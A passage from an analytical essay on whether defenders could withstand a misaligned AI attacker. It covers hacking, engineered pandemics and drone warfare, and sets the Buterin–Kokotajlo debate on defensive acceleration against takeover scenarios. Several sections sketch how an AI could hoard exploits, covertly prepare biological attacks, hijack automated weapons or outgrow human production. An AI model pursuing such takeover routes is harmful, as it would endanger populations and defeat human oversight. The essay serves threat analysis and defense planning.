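Defenders could write software that has no flaws of a given kind, so that they don't have to find those flaws before attackers do. In formal verification, people first write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. A programmer or an AI then writes the program along with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms every step.

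A valid proof about a program can cover every possible input, so it can rule out a whole class of errors, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it, however clever the attacker is. Testing usually covers only some inputs because there are too many to try. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

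Proofs also reduce how much defenders have to trust their tools. If an AI has to supply a proof along with its code, the people using it need to trust only the checker and the specification, and a checker can be far smaller than the AI. Barak and Edelman give formal verification as an example of how AI with short-term goals could help prevent attacks. They think people could formally verify far more systems and so protect sensitive resources from hackers.

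But the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. Suppose a hospital requires that only staff who have logged in can open patient records. A program can provably satisfy this rule and still let a logged-in cleaner read every record, because no rule forbids it. A misaligned tool could also put its flaw in something the specification doesn't cover. So people still have to understand the specification, although it may be much shorter than the program.

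A proof about software also assumes that the hardware does what its designers say. Lohn notes that hardware flaws can be difficult or impossible to patch, and that people sometimes leave them unrepaired because the fix would slow the machine. Verified software can't protect people from deception either. If an attacker persuades an employee to hand over a password, a correct login program will let the attacker in. Two of the four common routes in the NCSC's figures, deceptive messages and misuse of valid accounts, work this way.

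Most software in use today was written without proofs that it works correctly, and replacing it will take time. Murphy and Stone noted in 2025 that models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Models have improved a lot since then, but someone still has to find out what a 30-year-old program is supposed to do before anyone can prove that its replacement does it.

### Whether defenders could beat a more capable attacker

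Christiano was otherwise critical of Barak and Edelman's argument, but in a comment under their essay he called cybersecurity an unusual field in which it was particularly plausible that the defender wins even if the attacker is much more capable. He said this was not the case in 2022, and he feared that other things people need to protect would be harder to secure. But he accepted that hardening computer systems could at least delay trouble.

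Buterin makes a similar case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He grants that a superintelligent flaw-finder would find many flaws if only the attacker had it. If developers have such tools too, he expects them to find every flaw automatically before they release the software. He thinks flaws will persist in programs whose purpose is hard to state exactly, and in programs that don't matter much for security, where developers would rather add features than remove the last errors. He argues that neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

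Buterin assumes superintelligence on both sides, but his argument holds without it. Finding flaws and proving theorems are technical work, so defenders could do both with tools that are no better than people at strategy. But his evidence is weaker than his reasoning. It includes a decline in errors per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey produced by an AI research tool. He acknowledges he is more optimistic than most experts in the field.

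Christiano and Buterin are right if flaws run out, because a better attacker gains nothing by searching a program that has no usable flaws. Until then, a difference in ability matters a great deal, as the Firefox figures suggest. Mozilla had searched its browser with Opus 4.6, and soon afterward a better model helped it find more than ten times as many flaws. If an attacker alone had had the better model, it could have chosen among well over 200 flaws that Mozilla's search had missed.

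Glasswing doesn't yet show whether flaws are running out. The number of possible flaws it had found in open-source software rose from about 23,000 in May to nearly 38,000 in November, but Anthropic kept scanning, so the rise could reflect a wider search. Better evidence that flaws are running out would be several strong models searching the same unchanged program and finding fewer and fewer new ones. Lohn says people have so far discovered flaws at a rate that looks consistent with an endless supply, although the true number is probably finite.

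Developers also keep writing new code, which can bring new flaws, and AI helps them write much more of it. Defenders are therefore most likely to protect small programs that rarely change, such as the one that controls who can send commands to a power station, because they can prove those programs correct and isolate them from other systems. Whole hospitals or ministries, with thousands of programs and people, will probably stay vulnerable for much longer.

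### What hacking alone could achieve

A criminal gang has to reveal itself to demand a ransom, and each attack gives defenders something to study. An AI attacker that knew of the same software flaws could keep the best ones secret, collect access to many organizations, and use everything on one day. This wouldn't take superhuman strategy, since governments already place hidden access in other countries' infrastructure before a conflict. An AI attacker could also target the software that others depend on, as Mythos 5 tried to do in the British test.

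Breaking into a system is easier than keeping control of it. Defenders can disconnect a compromised machine, restore it from a clean copy and fix the flaw before reconnecting it. To keep control of a data center or an electricity grid, an attacker has to prevent this at every important site, even though people there can physically reach the switches. The attacker might do better to steal computing power quietly and leave everything running, because a blackout would lead engineers to look for the cause.

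Resilience therefore protects people even when prevention fails. Lohn's examples include secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots, which limit the damage from attacks that nobody foresaw, including those that exploit flaws no tool has found. But he warns that the spread of AI could remove these safeguards, because companies may build vehicles without steering wheels and control rooms without manual controls, and people forget how to do work that machines have taken over. If a grid's operators can no longer run it by hand, disconnecting its computers to stop an attacker would also cut off the power.

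## Biological attack and protection

Biology is where equally good AI tools seem most likely to favor an attacker. Doctors can't restore a person from a clean copy, as engineers can with a hacked computer. A new vaccine has to pass trials, factories have to make it, and billions of people have to agree to take it. But an AI attacker needs laboratories, materials and people to do the work before it can infect anyone, and any of these can fail or give it away.

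### How an outbreak outruns a vaccine

Some malicious software also copies itself from one machine to the next, as WannaCry did. But a patch can travel over the same network just as fast, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. With a vaccine, a factory has to make every dose and somebody has to inject it.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) uses the omicron variant of COVID-19 to show how much the delay in producing a vaccine matters. Scientists in South Africa sequenced omicron in November 2021. A hundred days later, it had infected a quarter of the US population and as much as half of Europe's. US and G7 plans allow the same 100 days to produce a vaccine once scientists have sequenced a new pandemic virus. If infections double every three days, one case could in principle become 8 billion in that time (2^33 is about 8.6 billion). Real outbreaks slow down long before that, but an attacker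 could start outbreaks in many cities at once.

Contagion also helps defenders, because they can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone perfectly, whereas a hacker may need only one open flaw. An epidemic keeps growing only if each infected person infects more than one other on average, so defenders need to push that average, called the reproduction number, below 1. If the number is 3, and masks and cleaner air together cut transmission by 70 percent, each case leads to an average of 0.9 new ones, and an outbreak that begins with 1,000 people dies out after about 10,000 cases.

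### What the attacker needs first

AI has improved fastest on work that a computer can check in seconds. In biology, checking often requires an experiment that takes days or weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so researchers have to test them in the real world. An attacker would also have to test its designs, and those tests could attract attention.

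Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the necessary laboratory skills. He thought the main protection was that nobody had credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, and he proposed a treaty against the experiments that would identify one. Keeping such knowledge secret would protect people less against an AI that is superhuman at biology, though the AI would still have to test its predictions.

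An AI attacker could hire people, deceive them or use an automated laboratory. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still built and configured it, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. Its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. So an attacker still needs human help, but it may need fewer people each year.

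### Whether AI helps people in the laboratory

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory found little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how scientists make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone.

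Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group got further through most procedures. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to finish.

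One interpretation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from experience and can't easily learn from text. In support of this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another cause, which was that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before the practical work, and a computer could have worked out the right choice. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but only 29 ended up using a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (about 41 percent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

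AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But novices using AI still did worse than the models did alone. On a test of solving virology lab problems, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

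This gap matters because an AI attacker would give the instructions itself. A novice in the trial had to know what to ask and notice when an answer was wrong, while someone working for the attacker would mainly have to follow directions and describe what happened. The attacker could also hire trained people, who probably benefit more from AI because they can recognize bad advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI systems have sped up trained researchers' work but did little for the novices in their trial.

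Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for any protection. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, and argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial doesn't settle this, because participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and didn't have to combine the steps into one project. Real attackers would have to do more, but they could also take longer than eight weeks.

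Several AI companies added filters to their models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. These filters restrain the people who use a model, but they would do nothing against an AI attacker that had copied itself to computers it controlled.

### Five kinds of protection

No single measure covers the whole period from the attacker's first purchase to the end of an outbreak. The most important difference between the measures is whether they work against a pathogen nobody has seen before.

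| Protection | When it has to be ready | Does it work against an unknown pathogen? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Before the attacker buys materials | Checks on customers do, checks on sequences often don't |
| Early detection | Before the release, running every day | Yes, if it reads all the genetic material in a sample |
| Respirators | In storage, then with workers within about a day | Yes, if people catch it by breathing |
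| Clean indoor air | Installed before the outbreak | Yes, if it spreads through indoor air |
| Vaccines and drugs | About 100 days after sequencing, under current plans | Mostly no |

Defenders can protect people from unknown pathogens because a pathogen has to enter the body to harm someone. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* attributes more than 95 percent of the danger to attacks on people, rather than on crops or the environment. If this one writer's estimate is roughly right, defenders can concentrate on keeping pathogens out of people's bodies instead of trying to list every possible pathogen.

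### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order. Before filling an order, a careful supplier checks whether the sequence resembles a known threat and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most screening compares orders with databases of known threats. This method becomes less reliable when AI can design sequences that look unlike anything in nature. Checks on customers don't have this weakness, but they depend on laboratories keeping their accounts secure.

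The US government issued a stricter DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders and customers and report suspicious orders. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and that extending it to privately funded buyers would take an act of Congress. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are making similar efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) says foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the US market.

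Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also calls for 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a simplification, suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen and that each of these catches nine in ten dangerous orders. If buyers can't tell which suppliers screen, they would catch about 72 percent of dangerous orders overall. That would cut unauthorized access less than fourfold, far short of the more than hundredfold reduction Esvelt hoped for from secure and universal screening. But someone placing three such orders would have a 98 percent chance of being caught at least once, so the new duty to report suspicious orders may do as much good as refusing them.

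### Early detection

Doctors notice an outbreak when patients come in with unusual symptoms. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) distinguishes a "Wildfire" pandemic, so lethal and contagious that frightened workers abandon essential services, from a "Stealth" pandemic, which spreads with few symptoms and does its harm years later. Doctors might not recognize a Stealth pandemic until it was too late to help most of the people infected.

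Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and looking for any sequence whose share keeps growing exponentially. Unlike ordinary PCR tests, which find only sequences chosen in advance, this doesn't require knowing what to look for, and a pathogen can't spread widely without producing this pattern. He estimated that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic worldwide network might cost tens of millions.

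*The Four Pillars*, a 2025 plan for defending against unknown pathogens, aims to detect any new one at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, that means detecting it when about 0.1 percent of people, or 8 million, have been infected. Because growth is exponential, a system 100 times more sensitive would add only about 20 days of warning. Detection can therefore start a response, but other protection has to be ready by then.

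### Masks and clean indoor air

*The Four Pillars* favors elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. A typical one costs less than $50, lasts more than ten years in storage and lets in at most 1 percent of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that filter inhaled and exhaled air this well, the healthy person's exposure falls about 10,000-fold.

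Society could keep running if the people who maintain power, water, food and hospitals had respirators and most others stayed at home. *The Four Pillars* cites estimates of 12 to 45 million such workers in the United States. Esvelt's own count was around 34 million, just over 10 percent of the population. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Workers would need them within about a day, so governments would have to buy them in advance and store them nearby.

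Even good equipment fails if people don't use it properly, and CIDRAP gives the same caution about air purifiers in nursing homes. People have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, and in a Stealth pandemic they would have no reason to put them on. A pathogen that survived in soil or dust would be even harder to protect against, because masking infected people would not block the source.

Cleaner indoor air protects people who don't know they are in danger. Esvelt is most hopeful about ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometers, which kills viruses and bacteria but can't get through the outer layer of human skin or eyes. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter kills about 90 percent of the pathogens it reaches. A US body of industrial hygienists recommends a skin limit of 478 millijoules per square centimeter a day. That allows about one millijoule a minute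 over eight hours, enough to kill 90 percent every minute or two. Esvelt wants lamps that do it in seconds. They would need brighter light, and therefore more safety studies and higher limits.

Researchers are only starting to collect evidence from occupied buildings. In October 2026, a Canadian infection-control coalition announced hospital trials of a different device, which draws air past ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) cites earlier tests at the University of Leeds in which airborne pathogens fell by up to 99.7 percent. That figure is a maximum reported in a press release, and the hospital trials have not yet shown whether fewer people get sick.

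### Vaccines and drugs

AI could save little time by designing vaccines faster, because design is already quick. Esvelt says scientists can design a vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a virus. If AI reduced that to zero, a 100-day plan would become a 99-day plan. Most of the time goes to testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution. Governments could shorten these steps by building spare factories and agreeing on trial procedures in advance, though skipping too many tests might harm people or lose their trust.

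An attacker could also design a pathogen to resist existing drugs and vaccines. Esvelt therefore considers medical countermeasures unreliable against a deliberate attack, although he still wants governments to invest in them. New vaccines can also take a long time to develop, and after decades of work nobody has one against HIV. Because medical countermeasures are the slowest protection, they benefit the most from the others. If respirators and clean air keep essential workers alive, researchers can take much longer than 100 days to develop a drug or vaccine.

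Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says the lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and will also try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI favors attack or defense in biology. They think better detection, cleaner indoor air and new antiviral drugs can probably reduce the danger at least partly, whether or not the attacker uses AI. They also say the technology is hard to restrict because tools useful in medicine can also be misused, and many are free to download. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards on only 3 percent. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers faster or gives novices abilities they lacked.

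### Buterin and Kokotajlo on extinction

In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered pathogens, kills most people within hours and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin argues that even a superintelligence would probably not win so cleanly. The scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defenses stay roughly as they are today. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

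He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and his range is 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

The top of that range might stop a pathogen as contagious as measles from spreading, but the bottom would not. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold reduction each case would still cause 1.5 more. If better air reached only 70 percent of the places where people infect each other, it would cut transmission about twofold instead of fourfold, and the total reduction would fall from 18-fold to about 9.5-fold. An engineered pathogen could also be more contagious than measles.

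Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but he argues that even a good chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. He also says the defenses depend on three conditions: local authorities that the attacker doesn't control must run physical security, the attacker must be unable to disable everyone's defenses by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that people no longer want to protect themselves.

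Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be less tidy than the scenario, which he and his co-writers had kept short and simple. He could imagine "something more like a messy war". He agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including a biological one, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to prepare. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. He thought people would be in a grim position even in a messy war if the first superintelligence was secretly misaligned and both its company and the US government trusted it.

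Two other commenters had broader objections to Buterin's approach. Demski thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans could examine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction, doubted that anyone would build the defenses in time. He pointed out that COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in rapid defenses against the next pandemic.

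### The same exchange without superhuman strategy

Demski's objection is somewhat weaker against an attacker that plans only as well as the best people, because human planners could think of the same broad plans and prepare for them. But the attacker is superhuman at technical work, so it could still surprise them with its biology. This is a strong reason to prefer defenses that don't depend on identifying the pathogen.

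Kokotajlo's expectation that power will concentrate is also less certain if the AI has only ordinary strategic skill. In his account, a misaligned AI might prevent rivals through political maneuvering or by selling better products. An AI with ordinary strategic skill would have no special advantage at politics, but it could still sell better products. People might also hand it control because they trusted it, which wouldn't require great strategic skill.

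An AI attacker no better than humans at strategy would find a clean strike particularly difficult. It would have to prepare in physical laboratories for months, keep everyone involved quiet, and release all its biological agents before anyone reacted. Suppose it needs 20 helpers for a year, and each has a 1 percent chance every month of raising an alarm, deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody raises an alarm that year is about 9 percent. Better planning and automated laboratories could reduce the number of helpers, but an attacker with good human judgment would still know that the odds of complete success were poor.

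Killing large numbers of people is much easier than a clean strike, because a pathogen needs no further planning after its release. An AI with superhuman skill in biology but only human-level planning could cause a catastrophe if it found a laboratory and a few people willing to help. A permanent takeover would take far more strategy, because the attacker would still have to outlast the surviving governments. A human-level limit on AI strategy therefore protects people much better from a biological takeover than from mass death.

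Buterin's deterrent could work on this attacker while it depends on people for electricity, because survivors of a failed attack could switch it off. The deterrent would work less well if the attacker expected people to switch it off even if it didn't attack. The attacker might threaten to release a pathogen instead, but Esvelt notes that anyone can fake data showing that a new virus could cause a pandemic. Governments might not believe the threat without proof, and providing proof could expose the laboratory.

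Of the conditions on Buterin's list, a strategic plateau helps least with hacking, because hacking is technical work. An attacker could break into the computers that analyze wastewater and delete the warning. Hacking would not destroy 40 million respirators stored in warehouses, though it might disrupt their delivery. Defenders also don't need to trust an AI tool to use respirators, since workers can test the fit and the filters with simple equipment. If a possibly misaligned model designed a vaccine against a new pathogen, the vaccine would be much harder to check quickly.

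Yudkowsky's objection holds no matter how well the attacker plans, because it is about the defenders. *The Four Pillars* estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, if someone made a concerted effort. The new US screening policy came out 15 months late.

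## Engineering and defensive acceleration

Even if an AI attacker could design a better drone than any human engineer, it would still need motors, batteries, explosives, a factory with electricity, and somewhere to test prototypes. People control nearly all of these things today. So in engineering, unlike in hacking, defenders start with an advantage that doesn't depend on how good their AI is. That advantage will shrink as they let AI run more of the machinery.

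### From a design to a stockpile

The United States needs no new design to replace missiles it has already fired, so any delay comes from the rest of the process. It used about half of its Patriot interceptors in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that restoring the prewar stock will take three years or more. CSIS concludes that the problem is now time rather than money. The Navy has asked for 785 Tomahawk cruise missiles in its 2027 budget, compared with an average of 86 a year over the past decade, but the first of them would not arrive until March 2030. Lockheed Martin makes 96 THAAD ballistic missile interceptors a year and needs more buildings and tools to reach its goal of 400.

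For one type of air-launched cruise missile, CSIS expects the government to take six months to sign a contract, the manufacturer 36 more to deliver the first missile, and another 11 to deliver the rest. If AI eliminated the contract stage and halved the other two, the order would still take almost two years.

Simpler weapons are much quicker to make. Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). But even a simple weapon needs testing and permission. *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a British-Ukrainian interceptor that engineers spent the summer and autumn of 2024 testing and refining. It was ready for mass production at the beginning of 2025, and factories had capacity from February, but a legal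 problem over intellectual property delayed production until the autumn.

An AI attacker wouldn't let an unresolved patent question delay it, but it would have to buy from suppliers, who may ask who the customer is. An order large enough to equip an army is also harder to hide than stolen computing power.

### What drones cost to send and to stop

The war in Ukraine is an unusually well-documented contest between two sides that have similar technology and keep improving it. Russia's standard long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it builds under the name Geran. A Shahed costs about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million, so a defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. Supply is an even bigger problem. Russia makes more than 6,000 attack drones a month, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries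 to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026). The United States makes about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year, enough to fire one at each drone Russia makes in about three days.

Ukraine's solution was the interceptor drone, which rams the Shahed or explodes next to it. Interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeed more than 60 percent of the time, so destroying a Shahed costs at most about $8,300 on average, less than a quarter of what the Shahed cost. From January to late April 2026, one Ukrainian company's interceptors shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

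Neither side kept its advantage for long. The table combines RUSI's account with prices from Air Force Times and Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis of what it costs to stop the newer jet-powered Shaheds.

| Russian change | Ukrainian response | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Flying low, below most radar | Microphones, spotters and mobile machine-gun crews | About 50,000 personnel |
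| Flying at up to 13,000 feet, out of machine-gun range | Interceptor drones | $3,000 to $5,000 each |
| Using jet engines | Faster interceptors and small missiles | About $10,000 to $20,000 each, at target prices |

In the week of November 22 to 28, 2026, Ukraine stopped 77.4 percent of 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds and 91 percent of the other drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The jet-powered drones made up nearly 60 percent of the drones Russia launched that week but almost 80 percent of those that got through. Ukraine had stopped 66 percent of them in October, so it may be getting better at stopping them, though one week is weak evidence.

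The price of an interceptor also leaves out much of the cost of using it. Delo.ua gives a hypothetical example in which a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to destroy 100 jets, and spends another $400,000 on detection, crews and upkeep. Destroying each jet then costs $24,000.

Defenders also have to consider the value of what they are protecting. In another of Delo.ua's examples, a hit on a site would do $2 million of damage, and an extra layer of defense would lower the chance of a hit from 20 to 15 percent. That saves $100,000 per attack on average, so the layer is worth having if it costs less than that, whatever the drone cost the attacker.

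An attacker may keep attacking despite good defenses. Fewer than 10 percent of Shahed drones hit their targets, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, so each hit costs Russia more than $350,000. CSIS still considers the Shahed the most cost-effective weapon in Russia's long-range arsenal.

Ukraine does far worse against ballistic missiles. It intercepted 10.2 percent of them in 2026, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026). In one attack in November it stopped four of 36, which President Zelensky blamed on a shortage of Patriot interceptors. The United States has approved the sale of 500 more, but deliveries may not begin until late 2030. But for an AI attacker starting without factories, ballistic missiles would be much harder to make than drones.

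*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) draws on radar engineering and air defense operations to challenge the common belief that drones favor the attacker. Ukraine's success against slow drones supports the paper's argument, but that success depends partly on geography. Shahed drones have to cross hundreds of kilometers of Ukrainian territory, and defenders can shoot at them all the way. RUSI points out that cheap interceptors have a short range. Drones can fly around interceptors that are all in one place, and covering a whole border takes so many that the defense is no longer cheap. Defenders face the same difficulty in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. An AI attacker might also launch drones from inside the country, which would leave defenders little distance in which to shoot them down.

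Some defenses are even cheaper. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Quick Look at the Cheap Ways to Shoot Down Strike Drones* reports that a Gepard, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, can destroy a Shahed for $300 to $1,000, and that a shot from a British laser costs £10. But these lasers work less well in bad weather and reach only a few kilometers, so they can protect a power station but not a region.

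### When AI runs the factories and the weapons

People still do most of the flying in this war. A Ukrainian commander quoted by Air Force Times said the unit's pilots mostly steer by hand because AI features are useful but "sometimes they just aren't working". But the Octopus already guides itself in the last part of its flight, and armies have good reason to automate more because pilots get tired and the enemy can jam their radio links.

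An AI attacker could take over an automated army instead of building one. If 10,000 drones run on the same model, an attacker that gains control of the model gains control of all of them. The same applies to a factory where machines do the work and AI schedules it. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and Buterin warned in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that robot armies would remove this check on dictators. They would also remove it for an AI that took over the chain of command.

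Kokotajlo thinks these forces would decide the outcome even if defenders had protected everything else. In the scenario he co-wrote, AI runs a huge industrial expansion in the United States and China, and by 2030 it has produced vast numbers of robots and drones. He accepts that Buterin's defenses could prevent a clean first strike. But a country like France could have an unhackable power grid and still lose to an army that large.

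Finnveden suggested that a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system controlled all its forces, though he worried that the systems might all be misaligned and cooperate. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces so that they would survive the misalignment of its leading company's AI, but he gave three reasons to think it wouldn't: doing so would slow the country down in its race with China, the country's leaders would already have decided that the AI was aligned, and the AI would be superhuman at politics. A strategic plateau weakens only the last reason, so a government in a hurry could still give control of its weapons to an AI that was no better than humans at strategy.

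How long people keep their advantage in production depends on how fast the attacker's share can grow. Suppose an attacker controls 1 percent of the world's factories, and everyone else's capacity stays the same. If the attacker's capacity doubles every year, catching up takes more than six years. If robots that build more robots cut the doubling time to three months, the attacker catches up in about 20 months.

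### Defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means deliberately developing protective technology faster than the technology it protects against. Buterin proposed it in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in favor of technological progress in general. Buterin agreed that delaying technology usually does a lot of harm, but he thought people should choose which technologies to speed up. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere had already discussed this idea as "differential technology development". Buterin also wanted protection that doesn't require people to hand power to a central authority.

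His essay divides defense into four categories:

- Large-scale physical defense includes missile defense, but he thinks the most underrated kind is infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break down.
- Biological defense includes cleaner air, tests and vaccines.
- Cyber defense covers attacks in which reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet.
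- Information defense covers disputes in which they can't, such as arguments over misinformation.

In his argument for decentralization, Buterin says he thinks Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. In *d/acc* (2025), he adds that the central authority can itself be the source of the danger. For example, he blames centralized decision-making for the World Health Organization's delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 was airborne.

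An AI attacker gives defenders a more practical reason to avoid central control, because one break-in could disable a centralized defense or turn it against the people it protects. Decentralized use doesn't remove this risk if one company runs the system. Buterin's first essay praised Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. This also disconnected some Ukrainian units and left parts of the front unable to intercept drones.

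Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Ukrainian units, for example, use small drones both to intercept and to attack. Protection that anyone can copy freely is also hard to make money from, so he has spent years designing ways to fund it. In one, jurors compare pairs of projects, and AI models extend their judgments to thousands of others.

The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that if superintelligence might be only six years away, building defenses is too slow, and governments also have to slow down the dangerous technology. His January 2025 essay offers two ways to gain time.

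The first is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop AI that causes harm. Buterin suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. An oil company would then have to pay for fuel shortages if an AI hijacked its pipeline, which would give it a reason to spend more on security.

The second is a "soft pause" on computing, for use only if AI begins to look dangerous. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures each week from major international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This would hurt an attacker that runs in large data centers, but it would also switch off most of the defenders' AI. The scheme exempts consumer hardware by design, so an attacker that had spread to hijacked home computers would keep running, though probably with much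 less capable models. Buterin considers both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop in five years.

### Body armor and police

In his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*, Buterin wrote that defense should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to hunt down the wolves. Kokotajlo said this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He wrote that armor is better when people can have it, but that society deals with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. He wanted to choose between the two approaches case by case. Buterin had conceded much of this in 2023, when he wrote that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear literal body armor.

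Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree more about AI itself. Kokotajlo thinks people should concentrate on keeping the leading AIs aligned, and that the world may be able to tolerate weaker ones that aren't. He wants countries to jointly regulate the development of advanced AI. Buterin also supports slowing down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. But he worries that a single dominant AI would leave people with no way to resist if it turned out to be misaligned.

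For physical weapons, Kokotajlo has the stronger case. Ukraine stops more than 80 percent of Russia's drones, but Russia makes thousands more each month, and RUSI concludes that European countries in Ukraine's position would ultimately need weapons that can destroy the factories. Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that software may become extremely hard to hack but that physical things can't be perfectly secure, since even a fairly weak laser can cut through matter. Defenders can rely more on protection where one fix covers every copy, as with software, or where one measure works against many threats, as clean air does. If an AI is building weapons, defenders would have to find its factories and the computers it runs on.

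### What a six-month lead is worth

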